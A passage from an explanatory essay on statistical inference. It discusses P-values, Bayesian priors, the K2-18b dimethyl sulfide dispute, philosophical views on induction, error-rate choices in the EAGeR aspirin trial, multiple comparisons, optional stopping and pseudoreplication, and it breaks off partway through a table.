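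The guarantee also ends when the population changes. If the hospital starts sending patients home earlier, past errors may be a poor guide to future ones. No calculation on the old records will reveal this, but new outcomes will. If 25 of the next 100 intervals are wrong when about 10 should be, the hospital has good reason to look for a change.

A prediction can also be reliable when the cause is unknown. With enough past readings, the laboratory could predict the next tissue's force very well without knowing whether the compound or the warm afternoon was responsible.

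### Priors and lists of models

The direct probabilities that Bayesian methods give depend on the prior distribution, and the prior can have a large effect when the experiment is small. The laboratory's estimate of the increase in force is 24 units, with a standard error of 5.77. Someone who doubts that such compounds do much might choose a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5. Combining this prior with the laboratory's result gives an estimate of about 10 units, if we treat the standard error as known. Someone who starts with a very spread-out prior gets an estimate of about 24.

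Evans accepts that researchers choose the model and the prior, and that the problem rarely determines either. He compares these choices to the premises of a logical argument. Correct rules of inference make an argument valid, but its conclusion is only as trustworthy as its premises. He therefore wants researchers to use models and priors that data can contradict, and to check the model first and then the prior. A prior conflicts with the data if the data would be very surprising to someone who held it.

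The sceptical prior fails this check. If it were right, an estimate at least as far from zero as 24 would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 experiments. The sceptic should therefore reconsider the prior, but might reasonably reconsider the experiment too, since a warm afternoon could produce the same conflict between the prior and the data. Evans recommends choosing priors by a documented procedure for turning expert knowledge into probabilities. He offers no general principles for choosing the model, although he calls the model the most important ingredient.

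Bayesian results also depend on which models the researcher compares. Researchers usually compare models with the Bayes factor, a ratio like Royall's, except that the probability of the data under each model is averaged over that model's prior. A Bayes factor of 1,000 means that the data were 1,000 times as probable under the first model as under the second, but it gives no information about a third model that nobody included.

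### Dimethyl sulfide on K2-18b

A recent dispute in astronomy shows how much a conclusion can depend on which models are considered. The planet K2-18b orbits a small red star. When it passes in front of the star, some starlight travels through its atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. Astronomers work out which gases are present by comparing the resulting spectrum with models of different mixtures.

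*New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, April 2025) reported evidence of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), the closely related dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both. On Earth, DMS comes mostly from living things, especially marine plankton, so the report suggested possible life there.

The team had observed the planet with the mid-infrared instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. They began with a model that contained 20 molecules, in which only DMDS stood out. When they removed it, DMS stood out instead, because the two gases absorb at similar wavelengths. They then compared a model containing methane, carbon dioxide, DMS and DMDS with one containing only methane and carbon dioxide. The Bayes factor favoured the four-gas model by about 45 to 1, which the team expressed as a significance of 3.2 sigma.

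A significance of 3.2 sigma corresponds to a P-value of about 0.001, which can make a result sound more certain than it is. Kipping and Benneke (2025), in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances*, point out that the usual conversion from Bayes factors gives only an upper limit on sigma, and they urge astronomers to stop using it. The practice goes back to a 2013 paper that Benneke co-wrote. As with the positive blood test, how strongly to believe the result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance of finding either gas would now put it at about 31%, and only if the two-gas model were the sole alternative.

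In *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original comparison, then added each of 90 hydrocarbons in turn to the model with methane and carbon dioxide. All 90 improved on the two-gas model, 59 of them by more than 2 sigma. The best was propyne, which scored slightly higher than DMS and DMDS together. Astronomers have found propyne on Jupiter, Saturn and several other bodies in the solar system, where nobody takes it as a sign of life. Welbanks and colleagues were showing that the same method would have let them announce a different gas, and they did not claim to have detected propyne on K2-18b.

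They also asked whether the spectrum contained any features. A test against a flat line gave P-values of 0.36 and 0.20 for the original team's two versions of the spectrum. Madhusudhan and colleagues had reported that the data favoured their four-gas model over a flat line by at least 3.4 sigma. Both results can be correct, because a flat line can fit the data acceptably while another model fits better. The 3.4 figure also depended on the prior for the flat line's height. When the original team allowed a wider range of heights, the figure rose to 3.8, and they reported the lowest value.

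In *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025) combined the mid-infrared data with earlier near-infrared observations. Adding DMS and DMDS made the model slightly worse with the original team's version of the spectra, but moderately better with the versions Luque's team prepared from the same raw observations. Ethane, which forms easily from methane in sunlight, explained the data about as well.

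Luque and colleagues also raised a physical objection that nobody could have drawn from the Bayes factor alone. The apparent features in the mid-infrared were so large that the atmosphere would have to be very warm and puffed up to produce them. The original analysis had put its temperature at about 420 kelvin, but the heat from the star could warm even a perfectly absorbing planet to only about 380. The original estimate was uncertain by more than 130 kelvin, which weakens the objection, but the near-infrared data also pointed to a cooler atmosphere.

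The original group then widened its search to 661 molecules in *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules* (Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025). Ten passed the group's threshold in both versions of the mid-infrared spectrum, and several of them scored higher than DMS. Only DMS also passed consistently in the near-infrared, which counts in its favour, but it did so only when the group assumed no offset between the readings of the two near-infrared detectors. When the group allowed for an offset, none of the molecules passed.

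Something similar had happened earlier with the same planet. From 2019, several analyses of Hubble Space Telescope data reported water vapour there at 3.3 to 3.9 sigma. One of them had left methane out of its models. The Webb telescope later covered a wider range of wavelengths, and the signal attributed to water turned out to come from methane.

By 2026 the question was still open. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) looked for more than 150 molecules on each of ten planets. They found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two other cool planets of similar size, but not on the other seven. This pattern makes an instrument fault less likely, since a fault should affect hot planets as well, but it doesn't identify the gas. Three molecules (DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane) passed in all five versions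 of the K2-18b spectrum. The group that ran the survey also made the original claim, and it too concludes that astronomers need more observations.

Those may take some time. Luque and colleagues estimated that a 3-sigma rejection of a flat line would take about 26 mid-infrared observations like the first one, give or take 13, and the telescope typically has only four chances a year. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) counts six passages that the telescope had captured with all its instruments. Researchers disagree even about carbon dioxide, which the original comparison assumed was present. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) notes that one reanalysis found no significant evidence of it, although Binet and colleagues cite later data in its favour. If astronomers do confirm DMS, they will still have to find out whether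 it could have formed without life, a question that *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) treats as unresolved.

Listing every possible model is not a practical remedy. Ten molecules can form 1,024 combinations, which gives 523,776 pairs of models to compare, and chemists have measured the absorption of hundreds of molecules. Astronomers therefore have to use chemistry to decide which gases could plausibly exist on the planet. That is defensible, but the Bayes factor then depends on the chemistry being correct and complete.

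### Hume's problem and Norton's answer

The insurer and the astronomers face a version of a philosophical problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. He asked what justifies an inference from cases we have observed to cases we have not. Logic can't justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread, which has always nourished us, will poison us tomorrow. Experience can't justify it either, since the argument that such inferences will work because they have worked so far is itself an inference of the same kind.

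The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general rule of induction, because inductions are justified by facts about their domain and no rule works in all domains. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences with the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Only the first inference is good, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

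This fits the cases above well. The policy limit justifies the insurer's conclusion, and facts about which wavelengths each gas absorbs, and which gases could form on K2-18b, would justify a conclusion about DMS. Researchers can also create some of the facts they need. For example, if they assign treatments at random, they know the probability of each assignment.

One objection is that we learned the licensing facts by induction too. Chemists concluded that samples of an element share a melting point after testing many samples of many elements, and that inference needed its own licensing fact. The chain of licensing facts seems to go back forever, run in a circle, or stop at a fact with no support.

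Norton replies that Hume's argument is aimed at a universal rule, which would have to justify itself, and that his own theory contains no such rule. He also denies that the facts all depend on a first one. They support one another like the stones of an arch, so chemists can use what they know about elements to check a thermometer, and use thermometers to check that knowledge. Norton's reply doesn't rule out the sceptic's possibility that beliefs supporting one another in this way could all be false, but working scientists rarely need to rule it out. The laboratory only needs its facts about muscle and temperature to be better established than its claim about the compound.

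### Methods that are justified relative to a model

The same question arises in machine learning. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, from the 1990s, show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if one averages over every way the world could be. Suppose a compound has strengthened contraction in four tissues. In half of the logically possible results for a fifth tissue, the contraction is stronger, and in the other half it is weaker. Without some reason to favour one possibility, past results don't help to predict the next one.

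Yet mathematicians have also proved that standard learning methods work. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald explain how both can be true. They argue that many learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules. The mathematics guarantees that the method will find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the set. For example, with 100 candidate rules and 10,000 independent cases, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those cases has at least a 95% chance of having an error rate within about 4 percentage points of the best rule's.

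This guarantee holds for any distribution, so it gives a reason to use the method. But the best rule in the set may still be a bad one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this justification is relative to the model, and the choice of model needs a separate justification. Norton would say it comes from facts about the domain.

On his website Meaningness, the writer David Chapman describes three levels at which people get statistics wrong. They can make mistakes in the calculation, misunderstand what it would show if its assumptions were true, or forget that they made assumptions and mistake a result about a simplified world for one about the real world. In the mouse experiment, someone might type in a reading wrongly, take P = 0.002 to mean that the compound has a 0.2% chance of being useless, or forget about the warm afternoon.

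Better software can prevent many errors of the first kind, and better teaching can prevent many of the second. The third kind requires somebody to keep checking the assumptions against the world. Chapman's example is the 2008 financial crisis. Many financial models assumed that house prices could not fall across the whole United States, because they never had.

Chapman concludes that there can be no general theory of induction. His examples support only a narrower conclusion, that particular methods failed when people used them carelessly.

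### Schurz's case for a universal method

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends the opposite view in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). His universal method, meta-induction, draws on several competing ways of making predictions, which might include a statistical model, an expert and a fortune-teller. For each new prediction, the user averages their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have done better so far.

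In the long run, weighting competing methods by their past accuracy is guaranteed to do at least about as well as the best of them. Suppose there are ten methods, and the error of each forecast is scored from 0 to 1. After 1,000 predictions, a standard weighting scheme will have an average error no more than about 0.034 above that of the best method. The proof does not assume that the future will resemble the past, so the guarantee holds even in a world without regularities. If one of the methods is to ask a fortune-teller, and the fortune-teller suddenly becomes the best predictor, the weights will eventually shift to that method.

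Schurz then uses meta-induction to justify methods that learn from observed regularities, because these have so far predicted better than their rivals. He argues that this avoids Hume's circle, because the justification for meta-induction comes from mathematics and not from its past success.

This is a serious answer to anyone who thinks that a method can never be justified independently of the domain. But meta-induction is compared only with the methods on its list, and if they are all poor, its predictions may be poor too. Schurz acknowledges this and claims that the method is optimal, not that it is reliable. In a 2020 paper, he and Paul Thorn described his account and Norton's as complementary, with local facts guiding particular inferences and meta-induction supplying the general justification that Norton does without.

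The guarantee also requires a long series of predictions with a known outcome for each. Weather forecasters have one, and so does a hospital that predicts lengths of stay. The laboratory has twelve readings from one experiment and no record of competing forecasts about its compound. It could build one by predicting the results of further experiments, including some on warmed control tissue. But somebody would have to suspect that temperature mattered before deciding to warm the controls.

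## Setting error rates and weighing the evidence in one experiment

Once the laboratory has chosen a t-test, it must still decide how many mice to use and how small a P-value to require. Both decisions affect how often the test will give a wrong result. Besides false positives, the test can give false negatives, where it fails to reject a false null hypothesis. The power of a test is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis if a real difference of a certain size exists, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

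With six mice per group, a standard deviation of 10 units and a threshold of 0.05, the t-test detects a true increase of 20 units about 88% of the time, but an increase of 10 units only about 35% of the time. To detect 10 units 80% of the time, the laboratory would need 17 mice per group. These calculations require the laboratory to guess the true increase, which is what it wants to find out, so Lew recommends plotting power against a range of possible differences. For researchers who treat the P-value as graded evidence, he suggests plotting the P-values they should expect. For example, if the compound adds 10 units, about half of experiments with six mice per group will give a P-value above 0.1.

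Few pharmacologists plan this way. In one 2018 issue of the *British Journal of Pharmacology*, Lew found a power calculation in only one of the 11 papers that used a threshold of 0.05, although all 11 claimed to follow guidelines that call for one. He thinks exploratory experiments can often do without one. He is more critical of researchers who calculate power afterwards, using the difference they observed, to argue that a non-significant result would have been significant with more animals. The calculation always supports that excuse, because a large P-value goes with low power at the observed difference, whether or not the effect is real.

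### The aspirin trial

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative. Naimi argues that these figures should depend on the consequences of each error, and uses the example of the EAGeR trial, which tested whether a low daily dose of aspirin helped women who had lost one or two pregnancies to have a baby. Aspirin is cheap and its side effects are familiar. Many doctors were already prescribing it for this purpose, although one of the investigators points out in University at Buffalo's *EAGeR medical trial* (2014) that nobody had proved it worked.

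Naimi concludes that the investigators could have tolerated a higher risk of a false positive and recruited fewer women. Raising that risk from 5% to 10%, with the same power, reduces the necessary sample by about a fifth. Naimi estimates that 200 fewer participants would have saved about $1.6 million of the trial's roughly $10 million cost. For tofacitinib, the drug for spinal disease, Naimi would have wanted a false-positive risk below 5%, because drugs of its class are newer and can cause serious infections, heart disease and cancer.

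*Preconception low-dose aspirin and pregnancy outcomes* (Schisterman, Silver and colleagues, 2014) reported that 309 of 535 women who took aspirin (58%) had a live birth, compared with 286 of 543 who took a placebo (53%). The P-value was 0.098, so the difference was not significant at 5%, and the investigators did not recommend aspirin for preventing pregnancy loss. If they had chosen a 10% threshold beforehand, the same result would have been significant. But in the smaller trial that Naimi describes, with 200 fewer women and the same percentages, the P-value would have been about 0.13, which is not significant at 10% either.

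The result also left open whether aspirin helps. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 percentage points fewer live births to 11 points more, so it included both no effect and the 10-point benefit the trial was designed to detect. Many women had not taken their tablets as directed. The NHS's *The Effect of Preconception-Initiated Low-Dose Aspirin on Human Chorionic Gonadotropin–Detected Pregnancy* summarises a later analysis that allowed for this. That analysis found six fewer pregnancy losses per 100 pregnancies, with an interval from 0.2 to 12 fewer. Such an analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment, because women who take their tablets as directed may differ from those who don't.

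One can also dispute Naimi's view of the consequences of error. If doctors are already prescribing a treatment that may be useless, a false positive could prolong the practice for decades. Women on aspirin also had more vaginal bleeding in the trial. Someone who gives these harms more weight might want a threshold of 5% or lower. The sample-size formula can't settle this disagreement, because it takes the error rates as inputs.

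### Does accepting a hypothesis require a value judgement?

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that weighing the consequences of error is part of science itself. He starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. In a hypothesis test, scientists make this judgement when they choose the threshold.

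Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists need only report how strong the evidence for a hypothesis is, and can let others decide whether to accept it. He answered that anyone who reports the strength of the evidence has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence is that strong.

Jeffrey (1956) nevertheless defended a version of that reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, suggesting that the scientist's proper task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses. How serious a mistake is depends on how somebody uses the hypothesis, which the hypothesis alone doesn't determine. We might be sure enough that a vaccine contains no active polio virus to give it to pet monkeys, but not to children. A scientific law has so many uses that no single estimate of the harm from error could apply to it.

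Jeffrey's proposal works well for reporting results. If the investigators give the difference in live births, its interval and P = 0.098, the report is useful both to a woman who would try a cheap tablet on weak evidence and to an official who would not pay for one. The words "not significant" are useful only to readers who share the threshold. But the proposal can't remove value judgements from planning. The decision to recruit about 1,200 women rather than 300 or 5,000 depends on how much it matters to miss a real benefit. Rudner's answer is also somewhat persuasive, because researchers have to decide when they have checked their data enough to publish any figure, and they should check for longer when lives depend on it.

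### Two instruments and a coin

A procedure with good error rates on average can still mislead in a particular experiment. *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gives an example in which chance determines how precise a measurement will be.

Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between two force gauges. Readings from the precise gauge have a standard deviation of 1 unit around the true force, and readings from the crude gauge have a standard deviation of 10. The laboratory takes one reading, x, and reports the interval x ± 16.45. This interval contains the true force almost every time with the precise gauge and 90% of the time with the crude one, so it is a 95% interval when averaged over the coin toss. But the laboratory knows which gauge it used, and 95% is wrong for both. It should report x ± 1.96 after using the precise gauge and x ± 19.6 after using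 the crude one.

Cox showed that trying to maximise power can lead to something like the first procedure. Suppose the laboratory tests whether the true value is zero, and wants to detect a value of 10. It could set a 5% false positive rate for each gauge by rejecting zero when the precise gauge reads above 1.645 or the crude gauge reads above 16.45. Averaged over the two gauges, this detects a true value of 10 about 63% of the time. Alternatively, it could reject zero when the precise gauge reads above 5 or the crude gauge reads above 12.8. The precise gauge then almost never gives a false positive and the crude gauge gives one 10% of the time, so the overall rate is still 5%, but the average power rises to 69%.

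The second rule is better over many uses. But under that rule, someone who gets 14 from the crude gauge would call the result significant at 5%, even though that gauge reads 14 or higher about 8% of the time when the true value is zero. They could do so only because the coin might have given them a better gauge. Cox thought that possibility was irrelevant if the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", and he concluded that researchers should calculate error rates for the instrument they actually used.

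Mayo (2025) agrees in *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* and stresses that researchers can follow this advice without giving up error rates. She notes that the statistician Erich Lehmann made an exception for some kinds of acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects batch after batch. Such a buyer may reasonably care about the average, but a researcher with one reading needs to know how good that reading is.

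### Why significant effects are often exaggerated

Choosing results by their P-values also distorts estimates of effect size. Suppose the compound truly adds 10 units of force. With six mice per group and a standard deviation of 10 within each, a difference must exceed 12.9 units to be significant at 5%. Every significant result will therefore overstate the effect, unless the readings happen to vary unusually little.

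Lew simulated this with 100 samples of five readings from a population whose mean and standard deviation were both 1. Across all samples, the median average was 0.97 and the median standard deviation was 0.94, both close to what theory predicts. Among the samples that differed significantly from zero, the median average was 1.2 and the median standard deviation was 0.78, because a high average and a small spread both lower the P-value. Researchers often express an effect as the average divided by the standard deviation, and the median of that ratio in these samples was 50% too high. None of these results counts as an error in hypothesis testing, since the null hypothesis was false and the test rejected it.

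The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant results, not from the test. Someone who reads a journal that publishes only significant results has reason to think the estimates are too high, but a laboratory that would have reported its estimate whatever the P-value has no particular reason to think so. The exaggeration increases with smaller samples, smaller true effects and stricter thresholds. Lowering the usual threshold to 0.005 would therefore reduce false positives but make the published effects more exaggerated.

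Nobody can tell from the twelve readings whether the laboratory's estimate of 24 units is too high, too low or about right, but the laboratory should allow for exaggeration if it plans to repeat the experiment. If it assumes the true increase is 24 units, it will calculate that four mice per group give 80% power. But if the true increase is 10 units, four per group will detect it only about one time in five.

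### Twenty colours of jelly bean

Lew explains multiple comparisons with a cartoon from the website XKCD. Scientists find no link between jelly beans and acne, so they test each of 20 colours separately. Only green gives P < 0.05, and a newspaper announces that green jelly beans are linked to acne.

If no colour has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni adjustment, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Requiring P < 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each colour keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it also reduces power. In the mouse experiment, it would cut the chance of detecting a true increase of 20 units from about 88% to less than 40%. The observed P = 0.002 would just pass if the compound were one of 20 the laboratory had screened.

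Suppose the test of green jelly beans had given P = 0.003. This misses the adjusted threshold, but Lew would still call it encouraging evidence about green jelly beans. In his terms, testing 20 colours raises the global error rate but leaves the local evidence unchanged. The adjusted test concerns the null hypothesis that no colour has an effect, while the P-value for green concerns green alone. In his view, testing mauve jelly beans cannot alter the evidence about green ones because it doesn't alter the data on them.

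Whether this is right depends on what the scientists want to know. If each test has 80% power, a significant result for green is 16 times as probable when green jelly beans cause acne as when they don't (0.80/0.05). Someone who already suspected the green dye can use that ratio, which the other 19 tests don't affect.

Someone with no such suspicion would first ask whether any colour causes acne. If none does, the chance that exactly one of the 20 tests is significant is 38%. If one colour does, there is a 30% chance that only its test is significant, and an 8% chance that its test misses the effect while exactly one of the others gives a false positive. The total is again 38%, and would be at any level of power. The cartoon's result is therefore no evidence that one colour causes acne rather than none.

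The two calculations are consistent. Green began as one of 20 equally plausible candidates, and the evidence in its favour only offsets that. The same applies to the trick deck of 52 aces and its factor of 52. So Lew is right that the other tests don't change the data on green, but readers need to know about them to judge how plausible green was at the start. If green had given P = 0.0001, however, chance would be a poor explanation, because only about one in 500 sets of 20 tests on ineffective colours would produce a value that small.

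Researchers also have to decide which tests to count. The scientists in the cartoon had already tested jelly beans without regard to colour, and counting that test would make 21. Lew notes that no rule determines where a family of tests ends. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease have settled on a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.05 divided by a million. Naimi attributes their success less to this threshold than to the checks and repeat studies that go with it.

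The aspirin trial raises the same issue, because its results do not establish that aspirin works only for women with a single recent loss before 20 weeks. In that group, 62% of women on aspirin had a live birth, compared with 53% on placebo (P = 0.045). Among the other women, the figures were 54% and 52% (P = 0.74). The investigators did not choose these groups to fit the data, because they defined them by eligibility at enrolment. But the two estimated benefits, 9.2 and 1.7 percentage points, are both imprecise, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between them about one time in five.

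### Adding data after a first look

Lew also considers a laboratory that tests five animals per group and gets P = 0.07. It adds five more to each group, and the combined data give P = 0.002. Many statisticians would object, because the laboratory gave itself two chances to find a significant result.

How much the added data raise the false positive rate depends on the rule the laboratory was following. In Lew's simulations, researchers who added data only when the first P-value was between 0.05 and 0.1 had a false positive rate of about 6%, not 5%. With a threshold of 0.005, the rate rose from 0.5% to about 0.8%. Adding data after every non-significant first result would have raised the 5% rate to about 8%, and testing the data many more times can push it far higher, as in Patra and Jha's simulations. But the extra animals also make a real effect easier to detect. Lew considers the procedure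 perfectly acceptable for a preliminary experiment if the researchers describe it. He also claims that P = 0.002 is the same local evidence as if the laboratory had planned on ten animals per group from the start.

This claim conflicts with his own account of the P-value, because the model behind a P-value includes the rule for obtaining the sample. The 0.002 was calculated for a fixed ten animals per group, but the laboratory's rule was to test five, look at the result and perhaps test five more, so 0.002 is not the P-value for the experiment it ran.

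Lew (2013), in *To P or not to P*, discusses a standard example of this problem. A coin lands tails five times and then heads, and two researchers want to know whether it favours tails. The first had planned to toss it six times, so the results at least as extreme are those with at most one head, which have a probability of 7/64, or 0.11, if the coin is fair. The second had planned to toss until the first head, so the results at least as extreme are those that begin with five tails, which have a probability of 1/32, or 0.03. (Lew's paper swaps these two probabilities.) The same tosses therefore give a significant result under the second plan but not under the first.

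Statisticians who follow Royall avoid this by comparing likelihoods. A coin that lands heads one time in six makes this sequence 4.3 times as probable as a fair coin does. The researcher's plan doesn't change this ratio, because the decision to toss again depended only on the tosses already made. According to the likelihood principle, such ratios contain all the evidence the data provide about the quantities in the model. A researcher who accepts the principle can look at the data at any time without weakening the evidence.

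In the 2013 paper, Lew takes a similar position. He uses the P-value and sample size together as a label for a likelihood function, which gives the relative support for every possible effect size. For instance, P = 0.01 with ten readings per group supports a difference of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no difference. He simulated experiments that added data when the first P-value fell between 0.05 and 0.15, and found that this rule did not change the likelihood function for a given final P-value. But he concedes that such a P-value is no longer the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme. His claim about local evidence is therefore correct for likelihoods but not for the P-value as his 2019 chapter defines it.

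Mayo rejects the likelihood principle. In *A weekend to binge read the strong likelihood principle* (2023), she compares a researcher who planned to take 100 readings with one who kept going until the average was 2 standard errors from zero and happened to stop at 100. The two have the same evidence under the likelihood principle, but Mayo disagrees because the second researcher's method was bound to reject the null hypothesis eventually, even if that hypothesis was true.

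Likelihoods provide some protection against this. If a researcher chooses two hypotheses beforehand and one of them is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio will ever favour the false one by a factor of 20 is at most one in 20, however long they keep collecting data. The protection disappears if they choose the rival hypothesis afterwards to fit the data. If they collect data for long enough, they can then always find some value that the ratio favours over a true null hypothesis by a factor of 20. Mayo's objection therefore applies to a researcher who stops at a convenient moment and then reports the best-supported value.

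The dispute is connected to Cox's two gauges. If the gauge the laboratory didn't use is irrelevant, every result it didn't get may seem irrelevant too, including those that would have made it stop earlier. Cox noted that likelihood ratios avoid his problem, since they are the same with or without the coin toss. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published what many people accepted as a proof that anyone who agrees with Cox about the gauges must accept the likelihood principle. Mayo argues that the proof is circular, though she acknowledges that some statisticians disagree. Birnbaum himself later called the principle a "monster". The two cases clearly differ in at least one way, since the coin toss had nothing to do with the force the laboratory was measuring, while the decision to stop depended on the readings.

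A laboratory doesn't have to resolve this before it acts. If it plans to look at the data halfway through and again at the end, a threshold of about 0.03 at each look keeps the overall false positive rate near 5%. If it has already looked without planning to, or has picked the best of 20 compounds, Lew recommends a fresh experiment, with a larger sample size fixed in advance, and a report that includes all the earlier results. Suppose 100 laboratories each screen 20 useless compounds. About 64 of them will find at least one significant result, but if each of the 64 runs a new test of its best compound, only about three will get a second significant result. Selection also won't exaggerate the new estimates, as long as the laboratories report all of them.

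This remedy suits pharmacologists, whose experiments are often quick and cheap. It is much less practical for a trial like the aspirin trial, which took four years to recruit its participants, so its investigators need to settle the error rates and the stopping rules before they begin. Even in the laboratory, a fresh experiment protects only against chance and selection. It would not correct for the warm afternoon if the technician kept to the same schedule.

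## Checking that the model describes how the data were produced

The model is faulty because it does not allow for the room warming up by the afternoon. To find faults like this, a laboratory needs to know what its model assumes. It also helps to think of the P-value as a distance between the data and all of those assumptions together.

### The P-value as a distance

Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, calls a P-value that measures this distance a divergence P-value, and distinguishes it from the decision P-value of a Neyman–Pearson hypothesis test. In simple problems the two are the same number, but reading it as a divergence P-value makes it easier to see what a small value counts against.

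Naimi gives the distance for a trial that compares a treatment with a placebo:

$$T = \frac{(\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0)^2}{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_1$ and $\bar{Y}_0$ are the average outcomes in the two groups, $s_1$ and $s_0$ their standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ their sizes. On a graph with the control average on one axis and the compound average on the other, the mice give the point (60, 84). If the compound does nothing and the rest of the model is right, the point should lie near the diagonal, where the two averages are equal. T is the point's squared distance from the diagonal, scaled by how much the averages typically vary. It equals 24²/(100/6 + 100/6) = 17.3, the square of the laboratory's t of 4.16.

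Converting the distance T to a P-value also requires an assumption. In a large trial, an analyst would use the chi-squared distribution, which here would give about 0.00003. But this method treats the standard deviations as known exactly, which is unreasonable with six mice per group. Student's t-distribution allows for the uncertainty in them and gives 0.002.

The diagonal also depends on assumptions. In Naimi's trial, the averages should be equal only if the treatment has no effect, randomisation balanced the groups, blinding held, and the patients who dropped out were not unusual. If any of these is false, the result can land far from the line, and T will not show which. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds that a faulty assumption can also make a P-value large. For example, if the technician had tested the compound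 in a cold room, the cold might have hidden a real effect.

Greenland (2023), in *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, compares this to reading a clock. "My clock shows 4 pm" is true even if the clock is wrong, while "it is 4 pm" assumes that somebody set the clock correctly. The laboratory can report that its averages lie far from the diagonal, but it has to check the other assumptions before reporting that the compound works.

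### The population and the assignment

According to Lew, researchers who check their assumptions often ask only whether the data are close enough to normally distributed for a t-test. He thinks it matters much more whether a definable population exists and whether the subjects resemble a random sample from it. Mice from a breeding facility are unlikely to be a random sample, and with cultured cells it can be hard to say what the population is.

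*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who tests whether breast cancer cells multiply faster than lung cancer cells by comparing one cell line of each type. No two lines multiply at exactly the same rate, so the researcher would probably find a difference even if the type of cancer had no effect. Growing more dishes of the same two lines would not help. The hypothesis is about types of cancer, so the researcher needs several lines of each type.

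Random assignment can replace random sampling if the laboratory only wants to know whether the compound affected these particular tissues. The assignment has to be strictly random, though, and Reynolds (2026) notes in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* that researchers often describe alternating or haphazard assignment as random. A technician who puts the first six mice caught into the control group may be selecting the slowest. Tossing a coin for each mouse is random, but it divides twelve mice into two groups of six only 23% of the time. Reynolds recommends using a computer program and recording its starting number so that others can reproduce the assignment.

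She also recommends randomising the order of testing, which would probably have solved the problem of the warm afternoon. In a random order, the chance that all six controls come first is one in 924. The laboratory could do better by testing three tissues of each kind in the morning and three in the afternoon, which is called blocking. Blocking requires someone to suspect that the time of day matters, but a random order gives some protection even against causes that nobody has thought of.

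Lazic and colleagues looked at 200 animal studies and found that 42% did not mention randomisation. Some of those researchers may have randomised without reporting it, but a reader cannot tell which ones did.

### Sixty cells from six mice

The t-test also assumes that the readings are independent, and researchers often break this assumption by counting the wrong thing. The sample size is the number of experimental units. An experimental unit is the smallest thing that could independently have received a different treatment. For Lazic and colleagues, true replicates have to meet three conditions:

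- the researcher assigns each unit to a treatment independently;
- the researcher applies the treatment to each unit independently;
- the units do not influence one another.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the technician dilutes the compound once and uses that solution on all six tissues, a mistake in the dilution will affect the whole group. Separate dilutions would let such mistakes average out. Researchers usually assume that these errors are negligible, which Lazic and colleagues say usually cannot be tested.

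Suppose the laboratory changes its experiment. It injects six mice with the compound and six with the control solution, then measures ten muscle cells from each mouse. It now has 60 readings per group, but still only six experimental units, because all the cells in a mouse received the same injection. Cells from one mouse also tend to be alike. Suppose the correlation between them, written ρ, is 0.5, which means that half of the variation in the readings lies between mice and half within them. With m cells per mouse, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be for independent cells by a factor called the design effect:

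$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

The 60 cells therefore carry about as much information as 11 independent ones (60/5.5). The formula applies to any clustered data, and *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses it for repeated runs of the same programming task.

If the laboratory enters all 60 readings per group into an ordinary t-test, the true standard error is about 2.3 times the one the test uses. Ordinary differences between mice then often look significant. When the compound does nothing, a test with a nominal 5% rate gives a false positive about 40% of the time. Measuring more cells makes this worse:

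| Cells per mouse | Cells per group | Equivalent number of independent cells | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 5% |
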